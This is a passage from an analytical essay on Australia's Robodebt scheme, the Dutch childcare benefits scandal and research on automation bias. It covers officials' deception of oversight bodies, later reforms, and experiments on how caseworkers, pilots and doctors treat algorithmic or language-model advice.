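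A second person might earn A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights and claim benefit from January to June while hiding the job. The tax office would hold the same annual figure of A$26,000, and Centrelink would have the same 13 reports of no income, but this person does owe A$6,370. An official who has only the annual total cannot tell the two people apart, so a mismatch justifies asking questions but not sending a bill.

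The result could also depend on the dates the employer gave. Holmes found that Human Services often averaged income over the employment period the employer had stated, and that this period might be wrong. If the first person's employer had correctly written July to December, averaging would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight worked and nothing to the others, and no debt would have arisen.

| | Income in each benefit fortnight | Income assigned by averaging | Debt claimed, before penalty | Debt owed |
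|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked July to December; employer's record covers the full year | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$6,370 | A$0 |
| Worked July to December; employer gives the correct dates | A$0 | A$0 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Worked all year and hid it | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$6,370 | A$6,370 |

The law required the department to use a person's actual earnings in the relevant fortnights, so averaging alone could not establish a debt. The penalty was even harder to justify because it required evidence that the person had broken a duty to report a change in income. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from Holmes's report by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, government lawyers seem to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt had broken that duty. Holmes called this "an extraordinary assumption". Under it, officials used the same average to prove both the debt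 and the misconduct.

### The savings target and the missing legal advice

Scott Morrison, the social services minister who later became prime minister, said in early 2015 that the welfare system needed a strong "cop on the beat". His officials expected the 866,857 reviews to save about A$1 billion, or roughly A$1,150 per review. Holmes thought the reasoning behind such estimates was poor. A mismatch did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and Human Services had probably already found most of the real overpayments for those years in the files it had reviewed.

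In 2014, before the scheme existed, Social Services obtained internal legal advice that using averaged income to decide entitlement might not be consistent with the law. On Holmes's reading, the written brief that Morrison received in February 2015 contemplated averaging and indicated that it would need new legislation. Morrison approved further work on the proposal. The paper that went to the cabinet's budget committee in March did not mention averaging explicitly and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015.

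The National Anti-Corruption Commission traced part of this omission to Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for detecting incorrect payments. Withnell knew the scheme would centre on automatic averaging, but told two Social Services officials that it would not involve averaging. Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner who ran the investigation, concluded that he had deliberately misled them and that this was serious corrupt conduct.

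Kilgour disagreed with Holmes about Morrison. Holmes had found that he understood the proposal to rely on averaging, had received a warning that this was unlawful, and did nothing to ensure that officials prepared the legislation. Kilgour accepted Morrison's sworn evidence that he had relied on his department's advice and had never said he wanted to avoid legislation. She thought it improbable that he would have noticed the inconsistency between the February brief and the March paper, because the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission and the committee was meeting for hours at a time for weeks. Morrison (2026) welcomed the decision in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*. Whether Holmes or Kilgour is right about Morrison, officials had written down the legal warning, and the committee that approved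 the scheme did not receive it.

Kilgour also blamed the conditions Withnell worked in. The compliance branch at Human Services was profoundly ignorant of social security law and had not properly involved the department's lawyers. A senior executive had put unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver the scheme on an unrealistic timetable and close to the first cost estimates. Kilgour thought that if anyone had obtained competent independent legal advice, the government would very likely have approved the scheme only with new legislation, if at all.

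The pilot gave officials another chance to stop. Its results implied that about 520,000 of the planned reviews, or 60%, would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Holmes found that senior managers judged the scheme by the number of completed reviews and the savings, and paid no attention to whether they should be running it. Biber's point about goals that are hard to measure applies here, but the incentive was somewhat worse because a wrong debt counted as a saving until somebody overturned it.

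### Ministers' praise

Throughout 2016 Human Services told its minister, Alan Tudge, that the scheme was a great success, citing unprecedented numbers of reviews. Holmes found that the department's briefings left out staff concerns and the system's problems, and gave Tudge material to promote the scheme publicly. He used it, and in December 2016 he said on television that the government would track down people with debts and warned them that "you may end up in prison".

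Complaints increased over the following weeks. Christian Porter, then social services minister, defended the scheme by pointing out that the government had sent 169,000 letters and received only 276 complaints, a rate of 0.16%. These letters were about mismatches, and not all of them led to debts. But a complaint rate is a bad measure of accuracy, since people may pay a wrong bill because they cannot find their payslips, or give up before they reach the right office. The pilot had provided a much better measure, and its results suggested that the scheme was inaccurate.

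In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that staff had warned about incorrect debts. The worker described errors such as counting income twice when the system misidentified an employer, and alleged that Centrelink officers could not check a result against evidence the person had already supplied. Tudge dictated comments for the journalist within 15 minutes of hearing about the worker's account, but none of them addressed the incorrect debts. The department called the claims incorrect in a media statement, although it had recognised that it needed to add a manual check. Holmes concluded that Tudge knew the scheme was producing inaccurate debt notices.

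Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. Holmes found that these deaths may have led to internal reviews of the individual cases, but neither department responded with a substantive review of how it was raising debts.

### How the scheme got past the Ombudsman and the tribunal

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Human Services paused the scheme while it made improvements. The Ombudsman could have stopped the scheme permanently by establishing that averaging was unlawful, and Social Services had the 2014 advice that it was.

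According to Holmes, Social Services officials did not mention the advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. The department then got new advice from one of its lawyers, who was under pressure and wrongly supported the scheme. When the Ombudsman asked for legal advice in February, the department sent both pieces together and said that the older one concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since adjusted the process. Neither statement was true. The department also withheld the 2014 instructions for the older advice, which would have shown that the advice did apply to the scheme.

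In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system was operating consistently with the law, and Human Services resumed the scheme, which ran for another two and a half years. When the Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, officials replied that averaging was the best evidence available when a recipient had supplied nothing else. Independent assurance can therefore do more harm than none if the body under investigation controls what the investigator sees.

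Kilgour found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that this too was serious corrupt conduct. In Kilgour's account, Human Services assured Wilson in 2015 that it would not use averaging, and Wilson later discovered that it had done so anyway. Instead of telling the Ombudsman this, Wilson supported the claim that the scheme was lawful.

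Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual government decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a parliamentary transcript, the minister Bill Shorten said Holmes had identified 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the use of averaging for all or part of a debt. The government did not appeal any of them.

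The Canberra Times reported that the tribunal's first-tier decisions were not made public, whereas an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. The departments could therefore avoid publicity by accepting their losses. Human Services could accept defeat in one case and keep using the same calculation on everybody else. A person who appealed might escape a wrong debt, but this did not help people who didn't know they could win.

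The scheme ended after a court challenge. In 2019 Deanna Amato, a former welfare recipient whose tax refund the government had seized, disputed her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In September the solicitor-general advised the government that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. In November the government conceded Amato's case and said it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

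### Counting the people and the money

The published figures for Robodebt look inconsistent, mostly because they count different things. The 866,857 in the budget plan was the number of mismatches to follow up, not the number of people or debts. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first class-action settlement in 2021, he said the government had wrongly claimed money from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid at least something, a figure that Holmes also used and The New Daily (2023) repeated.

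Shorten gave a higher number of people in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, saying the scheme had raised A$1.76 billion in debts against some 526,000 people. His dollar total is almost the same as Murphy's, so he may have been counting debts instead of people, since one person could have several. This is a guess, and 433,000 seems the safer figure for the number of people.

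The dollar figures also overlap. The government claimed about A$1.75 billion in all. It repaid the roughly A$750 million it had collected and cancelled the remaining A$1 billion. The 2020 class-action settlement, often reported in the press as A$1.2 billion, was mostly refunds and cancelled debts, as the government counted them at the time. Only A$112 million was new money for compensation. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, about 400,000 people shared the compensation, an average of A$280 each. More than half received less than A$300, and a quarter received less than A$50.

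A second settlement came after Holmes published evidence that was not available in 2020. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* values it at A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800, and says the government expected to pay them before the end of 2026. The payments needed their own law because they might otherwise have counted as income and reduced people's current benefits. Parliament passed it in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The two settlements total A$587 million in compensation. Government agencies had also spent A$971 million on the scheme, according to Money magazine. Officials had designed it as part of a package to save A$1.5 billion over five years.

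### Was it automation bias?

Robodebt is a weaker example of automation bias than it might seem. A computer produced wrong debts and a department sent them out, but automation bias requires somebody who sees the output, could check it and defers to it anyway, and such people are hard to find in this case.

Excessive trust in automation does not describe the compliance officers well. Officers warned that the debts were wrong, and if the Centrelink worker's account is right, orders stopped them from correcting errors. Human Services wanted most cases to go through online with as little staff involvement as possible. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Holmes's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Training officers to be more sceptical would have achieved little, since they were already sceptical and could not act on it.

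Their managers are better candidates for a kind of overtrust. They took a mismatch as a strong sign of debt and a large number of completed reviews as a sign of success, and Kilgour's finding that the compliance branch barely understood the law suggests that some of them honestly thought the calculation was sound. But they were trusting an assumption about how people earn money that Human Services itself had chosen and built into the system. Experiments on automation bias, by contrast, usually give an official a recommendation from somebody else's system.

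The conduct of Withnell and Wilson is even harder to explain as deference to a machine, because someone who believes a system's output has no need to mislead colleagues about how it works or hide its legal basis from an investigator. Holmes also found that Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, held back advice about unlawfulness in 2017 because she expected that the executives did not want it, which suggests that the problem was obedience to people.

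The evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful is also incomplete. Kilgour cleared Musolino of corrupt conduct, along with Morrison, Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services, and Catherine Halbert, who worked at Social Services. Holmes had found that Campbell told the consultants PwC not to deliver a report the department had paid for, to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. PwC gave Kilgour eight documents, and none recorded such an instruction. Kilgour also quoted Justice Murphy, who thought in 2021 that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that there was little proof they knew the scheme was unlawful. Murphy wrote that, given a choice between a conspiracy and a "stuff-up", one should usually choose the stuff-up. But he was writing before Holmes had gathered her evidence, and Kilgour found that at least two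 officials were dishonest. Most likely, a few people deceived others, and many more were ignorant, hurried or unwilling to ask.

Recipients may have placed more undue trust in the department than its staff placed in the computer. About 381,000 people paid, and some presumably assumed that a government demand must be correct. But payment is weak evidence of trust, because the department could take the money from a person's next benefit payment or tax refund.

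Robodebt also used much simpler technology than the AI systems that governments now promote. It involved no model trained on data, and a clerk could have calculated each debt by hand. Automation let Human Services apply an unlawful rule hundreds of thousands of times, but the rule would have been just as unlawful if staff had applied it manually. The scheme was meant to save money. The department was under no mandate to adopt AI, and no campaign had encouraged its managers to trust AI. Robodebt is therefore not evidence that promoting AI makes officials or citizens trust it too much.

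Robodebt is good evidence of what can happen after a government commits itself to a system, whatever the technology. Once the savings were in the budget and ministers had praised the scheme on television, officials had strong reasons to protect both. Holmes's account of the briefings suggests that promotion may weaken oversight when officials give a minister who is publicly praising a system material that supports the praise. It is hard to know how much difference the publicity made, since the savings target alone might have led managers to leave out the bad news. A department under orders to adopt AI could still face similar incentives.

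### Holding people to account

Holmes referred the six people in a sealed chapter, which Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports has since been released. In April 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission initially decided to take no action. Its independent inspector then found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and recommended that someone else reconsider the matter. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, decided in February 2025 that all six cases deserved investigation. Kilgour, who had played no part in the original decision, held 35 days of private hearings and published her findings in March 2026.

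Nobody will be prosecuted over the two corruption findings. Witnesses had to answer questions at the hearings, so key admissions they made there are inadmissible in a criminal trial. Kilgour did not think the remaining evidence was enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. She agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of how the departments ran the scheme and handled complaints, but said serious maladministration is not the same as corruption.

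### The reforms

Holmes mainly proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. Under the framework, people affected by a decision would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The monitoring body, which could be new or part of an existing one, would audit systems for technical faults, unfairness and bias, and assess how easy they were to use.

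In its *Government Response*, published in late 2023, the Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle. It did not accept Holmes's proposal to repeal the exemption that keeps cabinet documents out of freedom of information requests. Under that exemption, outsiders could not have seen that the 2015 budget paper left out averaging. Information Age reported that the government promised "appropriate oversight" of automation, possibly through a dedicated body. Brookes's *Robodebt ruins* reported more than A$10 million for the legal framework and for reviving the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog for government decisions, which an earlier government had abolished.

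Progress since then has been uneven. By February 2026 the government had told Kilgour that it had carried out the recommendations on legal advice in budget proposals and on how departments must deal with the Ombudsman. Officials now have to state whether a proposal needs new legislation and circulate any legal advice on that point with the proposal. Department heads and their staff must use their best endeavours to help an Ombudsman's investigation. These rules target the two deceptions Kilgour identified, and they would probably have done more to stop Robodebt than any rule about algorithms.

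The planned law on automated decisions does not yet exist. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 and was still considering a framework in August 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government included the framework in a set of AI safety priorities that were also meant to support the safe adoption of AI, including by the government itself (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). The industry minister, Tim Ayres, told ABC radio that the government wanted "always a person and responsibility in the chain of decision making" (The Nightly, *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*). Robodebt suggests that this safeguard is too weak on its own, because Human Services had plenty of people in the chain, but the ones who noticed the errors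 had no authority to act on them.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require a risk assessment before an agency automates a significant decision, an explanation for the people affected and, for high-risk systems, a way for an official to override the result, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also create a public register of systems and give the Ombudsman the power to audit them, which would fulfil Holmes's recommendation for a monitoring body. The departments deceived the Ombudsman in 2017, but the new duty to help the office makes it a more reasonable choice for this job than it would have been then. Bills from independent members seldom pass in Australia. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) complained that month that the government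 had still not committed to transparency or safeguards for departments' automated decisions. The July announcement does not really answer that complaint, because the government promised to develop a framework but not to make it binding.

Carney, whose tribunal decisions the government had ignored, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the new measures protect individual rights better and may help with some wider harms, but do little about the more powerful structural causes. The scheme's history gives this some support. A government that badly wants to save money on welfare could still pass a law making income averaging legal. It would have to defend the idea openly in parliament, which officials avoided in 2015, but recipients would find it no easier to produce old payslips.

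### The National AI Plan and cautious officials

In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan, which aims to attract investment, spread the use of AI and keep Australians safe. It relies mainly on existing laws and regulators, and omits the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that the government had proposed in 2024. It also provides A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise regulators. The institute is part of the industry department, which also leads the effort to build up the country's AI industry. This is not a full dual mandate, because the institute can't enforce rules, but regulators that rely on its advice will be getting it from a department that promotes AI.

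Robodebt exposes a gap in this approach. The government's policy on the responsible use of AI requires its departments to name accountable officials and publish statements about how they use AI. It defines AI, roughly, as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Robodebt's software divided annual income by 26, which involves no inference, so the policy would probably not have covered it. The slower reform of automated decisions could cover simple rules as well as complex models, and it may matter more to people on benefits than anything in the AI plan.

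The government also wants its own staff to use AI more. In a plan for the public service, published a month before the national one, it promised every public servant training and access to generative AI tools, and told agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Many staff are cautious. The Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinates government technology, evaluated a 2024 trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant involving more than 7,000 public servants. Most participants liked it, but only about a third used it every day. The evaluators reported that staff worried about its accuracy, were unsure who was accountable for its output, and sometimes felt there was a stigma to using it. Agencies did not choose the participants at random, so other public servants may well have been more wary.

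The evaluation cannot show that Robodebt caused this caution. People have similar worries about AI assistants in countries that had no such scandal, and a tool that drafts emails is very different from one that issues debts. To test the link, researchers would have to compare staff who worked on the scheme with similar staff who did not. Managers with adoption targets might still see the caution as too little trust and try to train staff out of it. But the Centrelink staff who distrusted the debt calculations in 2016 were right, so managers would first need to know how often the tool is wrong.

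## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and experiments on officials who receive algorithmic advice

Few people in the departments behind Robodebt both saw the computer's output and had the power to reject it, but the Dutch tax authority had caseworkers who did both. From 2013 it used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications that looked wrong, and caseworkers reviewed them. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

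About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, pays it in advance, checks later whether the parents were entitled to it and recovers what it thinks it overpaid. Fraudsters could exploit the advance payments. In 2013 the press reported that a gang had brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected housing and healthcare benefits in their names. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, promised more checks before payment, and the new model helped the office decide whom to check.

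### How the model worked

The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the most detailed official account in its 2020 report on how the office used applicants' nationality, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The office trained the model on past applications that were correct or incorrect. The model scored each new application from 0 to 1, with a higher score the more it resembled the incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare provider, and a scorecard gave points for each. Only an application that scored on several indicators could reach a high total.

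An employee told the regulator that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers. The office had told the National Ombudsman that staff checked, in principle, every application that scored above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that. If 100 a month was typical, the model sent caseworkers about 1,200 applications a year, a tiny share of the total. The office approved most of the others automatically.

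Nationality was one of the model's indicators from March 2016 at the latest until October 2018, and the tax authority said its use began in 2013. The model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, even if they also had another nationality. It put everyone else in a single group and raised their risk score. The office's director said this was never enough on its own to produce a high score. The office dropped the indicator after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

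Foreign parents must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit, so nationality has some bearing on eligibility. But the indicator was a poor test of lawful residence.

| Applicant | Meets the residence condition? | Did nationality raise the risk score? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, with or without another nationality | Yes | No |
| EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality | Yes | Yes |
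| EU citizen not registered | No | Yes |
| Non-EU citizen with a valid residence permit | Yes | Yes |
| Non-EU citizen without one | No | Yes |

The regulator pointed out that the office could have combined nationality with registration or a permit, which would have been more accurate and less intrusive. It therefore found the indicator unnecessary and unlawful. It also found the indicator discriminatory, because European human rights law requires very weighty reasons for treating people differently by nationality, and the office had none.

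A model trained on past cases can also repeat caseworkers' past suspicions. If caseworkers had checked foreign applicants more often, and the office had treated every unchecked application as correct, the model would have learned that foreigners made more mistakes even if they didn't. This is hard to rule out because the office did not document how it trained the model before March 2016.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) goes further than the regulator. Amnesty's press release about it, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), said that racial profiling was "baked into the design" of the system. The regulator thought there was too little evidence that the office had meant to distinguish by race or could have foreseen that it would. The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. A Dutch citizen of Moroccan descent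 counted as Dutch, so the nationality indicator alone missed many members of ethnic minorities. But Amnesty also warns about proxies, apparently neutral features such as a postcode that correlate with ethnicity. A model with dozens of indicators may contain some.

The regulator found that the risk model never used dual nationality, although a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database lists it as a major risk indicator. Staff did, however, look up second nationalities when they investigated suspected organised fraud. In January 2014 they profiled people by nationality without a risk model, searching a database for the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently claimed a benefit, including 6,047 people who had applied for childcare benefit. The tip behind the search concerned false tax deductions on 120 to 150 returns. In their own summary, staff found no link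 between nationality and benefit abuse.

### What the caseworkers saw

The system did not show caseworkers which indicators had produced a file's score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that caseworkers did not know why the system had selected a case. But they could see the applicant's nationality, which the office needed to check the residence condition.

This arrangement made the caseworkers' job unusually difficult. Someone who knows that the system flagged a family because of the distance to the nursery can check a map and dismiss the warning. A caseworker who sees only the warning has to guess what is wrong, and may settle on whatever already seems suspicious. It is now hard to establish how many caseworkers reasoned this way, but the office told them nothing that would have discouraged it.

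The tax authority also misinformed the regulator. In July 2017 it wrote that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the office's director admitted that this was partly wrong and partly incomplete. The Australian Ombudsman had accepted similar assurances about Robodebt, but the Dutch regulator demanded documents, questioned staff and inspected the computer systems. Even so, it published its findings three years after the first complaint.

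### What happened to families

A high score by itself could delay a payment and lead to a request for documents. The worst harm came from what the office did when it found or presumed a fault.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", Tweede Kamer, 2020), a report by a committee of the lower house of parliament, describes an all-or-nothing approach. If a parent had left out a signature or had not paid their full share of the childcare bill, the office demanded back the whole year's benefit, which the parent had usually already spent on childcare. The poorest parents received the largest benefits, so they faced the largest demands.

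Suppose childcare costs €13,000 a year and the benefit covers €12,000, but the parent pays only €900 of the remaining €1,000. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the parent would have to repay the full €12,000. In December 2019 the government began basing the benefit on the costs a parent had actually paid. At the same rate, the benefit on €12,900 of costs would be about €11,908, and the parent would have to repay about €92.

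If the office thought the debt arose from intent or gross negligence, it refused a repayment plan based on what the parent could afford. The parent in the example would have had to pay €500 a month for 24 months. The authority could seize the cars of people who fell behind or force them to sell their homes. The government said in 2020 that between 25,000 and 35,000 people had received the label "intent or gross negligence" from 2012 to 2019. A review of a sample found that the label was unjustified, by the standards of 2020, in 94% of cases. An internal memo of February 2016 had proposed applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. The committee could not find out what became of the proposal.

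The office also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents when it suspected a childcare provider of fraud. Its senior officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed, without figures to support it, that 80% of the parents were at fault. In the case the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, which involved 232 families, the office carried on even after investigators had concluded that the childcare provider had not committed fraud.

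The committee found that "fundamental principles of the rule of law have been violated", as the Associated Press quoted it in English. Many families were financially ruined, and *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (NL Times, 2024) reports that hundreds of children were removed from their parents' homes as a result.

### How much of this did the model cause?

Most of the financial damage would probably have happened without the model. Parliament passed the underlying benefits law in 2005 without a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions. The Council of State, which advises on legislation and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended one. The cabinet refused on the grounds that the benefits office would have to work like a machine and exceptions would disrupt it.

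The law did not require all-or-nothing repayment, though. In 2009 the government's lawyer told the office that it should assess each case individually and could reduce a benefit in proportion. The lawyer considered the strict reading only arguable. The office chose it anyway, and the Council of State, sitting as a court, upheld it until October 2019. In a speech presenting the findings of a later parliamentary inquiry, its chair, Michiel van Nispen (2024), still put much of the blame on politicians. He pointed to the missing hardship clause and to an article of the law whose meaning parliament had left unclear. The inquiry also criticised the court for approving the approach after its consequences were known, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

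If the tax authority's account is right, the model did not select the group investigations either. Those began with tips, and staff only sometimes looked up risk scores to add to the file. Amnesty International's own question-and-answer document, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. That seems fairer than the claim in Amnesty's press release that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people as a result of the system.

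The model made some families more likely to be checked because they were foreign. Without all-or-nothing repayment, an unfair check might have led to a late payment and a few hours of paperwork, which would still have been discriminatory but would not have bankrupted anyone. Together, the model and the repayment rule meant that non-Dutch parents were more likely to face an inspection in which any small mistake was disastrous.

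Politicians promoted risk profiling as a way to fight fraud, not as a technology. In 2013 a cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister, Mark Rutte, adopted a government-wide strategy against fraud that included the use of risk profiles, which was close to a mandate to adopt them. The committee had little direct influence on the benefits office, whose harsh approach was already under way, although Rutte later accepted that the committee's emphasis on toughness might have led staff to feel they could overstep limits. A funding condition probably mattered more. The office received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it saved as much every year by reducing unjustified payments, and its managers worked to that target until 2019.

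The junior finance minister accepted the regulator's conclusions, according to a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The tax publisher Nextens reports that the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Compensation was slower, and DutchNews.nl reported in *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) that many parents were still waiting for effective help three years after the government fell.

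The scandal did not end the use of such profiles. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes another discriminatory algorithm, used by DUO, the agency that pays student grants. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Experiments in the Netherlands

We cannot tell from the records whether the caseworkers trusted the model too much, but experiments can show how people treat advice they believe comes from an algorithm. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three such experiments in the Netherlands and published them as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Busuioc is one of the two political scientists who warned of "manufactured trust".

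The first experiment, with 605 participants, tested for automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines as such. Participants had to make a decision about schoolteachers after seeing a prediction of how the teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who thought it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often.

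In the second experiment, with 904 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background. The result for automation bias was the same, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect, called selective adherence, was about as strong whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

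Selective adherence can make a fair algorithm produce unfair results. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 20 teachers from the majority and 20 from a minority. If officials overrule 10 of the mistakes about majority teachers but only 5 of those about minority teachers, the remaining mistakes harm 10 majority teachers and 15 minority teachers.

The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the benefits scandal. There was again no sign of automation bias, and this time there was no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and of biased algorithms.

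This explanation is plausible but not established. Civil servants may differ from the earlier participants in other ways, such as training or experience with files. After months of headlines, they may also have guessed the purpose of a question about an algorithm and a minority teacher, and answered more carefully than they would at work. A researcher could test the explanation by repeating the experiment in a country that had no such scandal, or in the Netherlands once memory of it has faded.

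The experiments could also have missed small effects. If half the participants saw each label and had to make a yes-or-no choice, an experiment with 605 people could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 11 percentage points, and one with 1,345 people only gaps of at least about 8. A bias of 3 points could still matter to an agency that makes a million decisions a year. Selective adherence is even harder to detect because it is a difference between two groups' responses, so the failure to find it among the civil servants is weaker evidence against it than the sample size suggests.

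Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, not with how reliable the advice was, so people who overtrust both equally would show no automation bias on this test. The experiments do count against the idea that officials give advice extra weight because it comes from an algorithm. If they don't, telling staff to be wary of AI will do little about a habit of following any advice that comes with a score or fits a prejudice.

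Other research also finds that officials use advice selectively more often than they defer to it blindly. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed the ones that matched their own professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. This habit can protect the public when the officer is right and the system is wrong, but it also means a fair system will not correct a biased officer. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Thea Snow interviewed front-line officials who used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. However, interviews probably understate deference because people may not notice or admit it.

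### The older evidence from simulators

The term automation bias comes from research on cockpits, where the results were much more alarming. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) asked students to fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or recommended the wrong action. Participants knew that the gauges were always right.

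When the aid missed an event, the people relying on it also missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for people without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, participants followed it in about 65% of cases. Psychologists call these errors of omission and commission.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and found such errors among both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. Practice and instructions did not reliably prevent the errors, which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed mainly to attention. An operator with several jobs to do checks a machine less often when it seems to be working well, which is reasonable until the machine fails.

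The Dutch experiments conflict with these findings less than they seem to, because they made a different comparison. Skitka's team compared people who had a machine's help with people who had none, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared people advised by an algorithm with people advised by an expert. A pilot might miss the same events if a human co-pilot forgot to mention them. The simulator studies show that a certain kind of help makes people stop looking, and the Dutch experiments suggest that it makes little difference whether people think the help is human.

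### Professionals using language models

Language models raise the problem in a new form because they give advice in fluent prose, with reasons attached. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its answers. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the rest. The trial was small and the cases were on paper, but the training did not fully protect these doctors from being misled by wrong advice.

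An earlier trial with American doctors found the opposite problem. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 25 of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 for difficult diagnoses. Those doctors scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The tool could have helped the doctors a lot, but they mostly did not change their minds. Today's models are considerably stronger, so doctors lose more by ignoring them.

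Outside medicine, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. People reported thinking less critically about a task when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do it, and more critically when they had more confidence in their own. These are self-reports, and people may think less about easy tasks, which AI also does well. But if the link is causal, a campaign that raises staff confidence in AI without improving the tools would reduce checking. This is the most important result for a government with an adoption mandate, and it should be tested in an experiment.

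### Why the results differ

Workload explains some of the difference. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) found that people overlooked failures in an automated monitor when they also had to steer and manage fuel in a simulated flight, but caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only job. Participants in the teacher experiments had only one decision to make, while a caseworker with a long queue has to divide their attention, much as people did in the flight simulation.

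Time pressure has a similar effect. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people who had longer to decide moved further away from an AI's wrong prediction. An agency can give officials more time per case by reviewing fewer cases, but one that must recover the cost of its checks, as the benefits office had to, has a reason not to.

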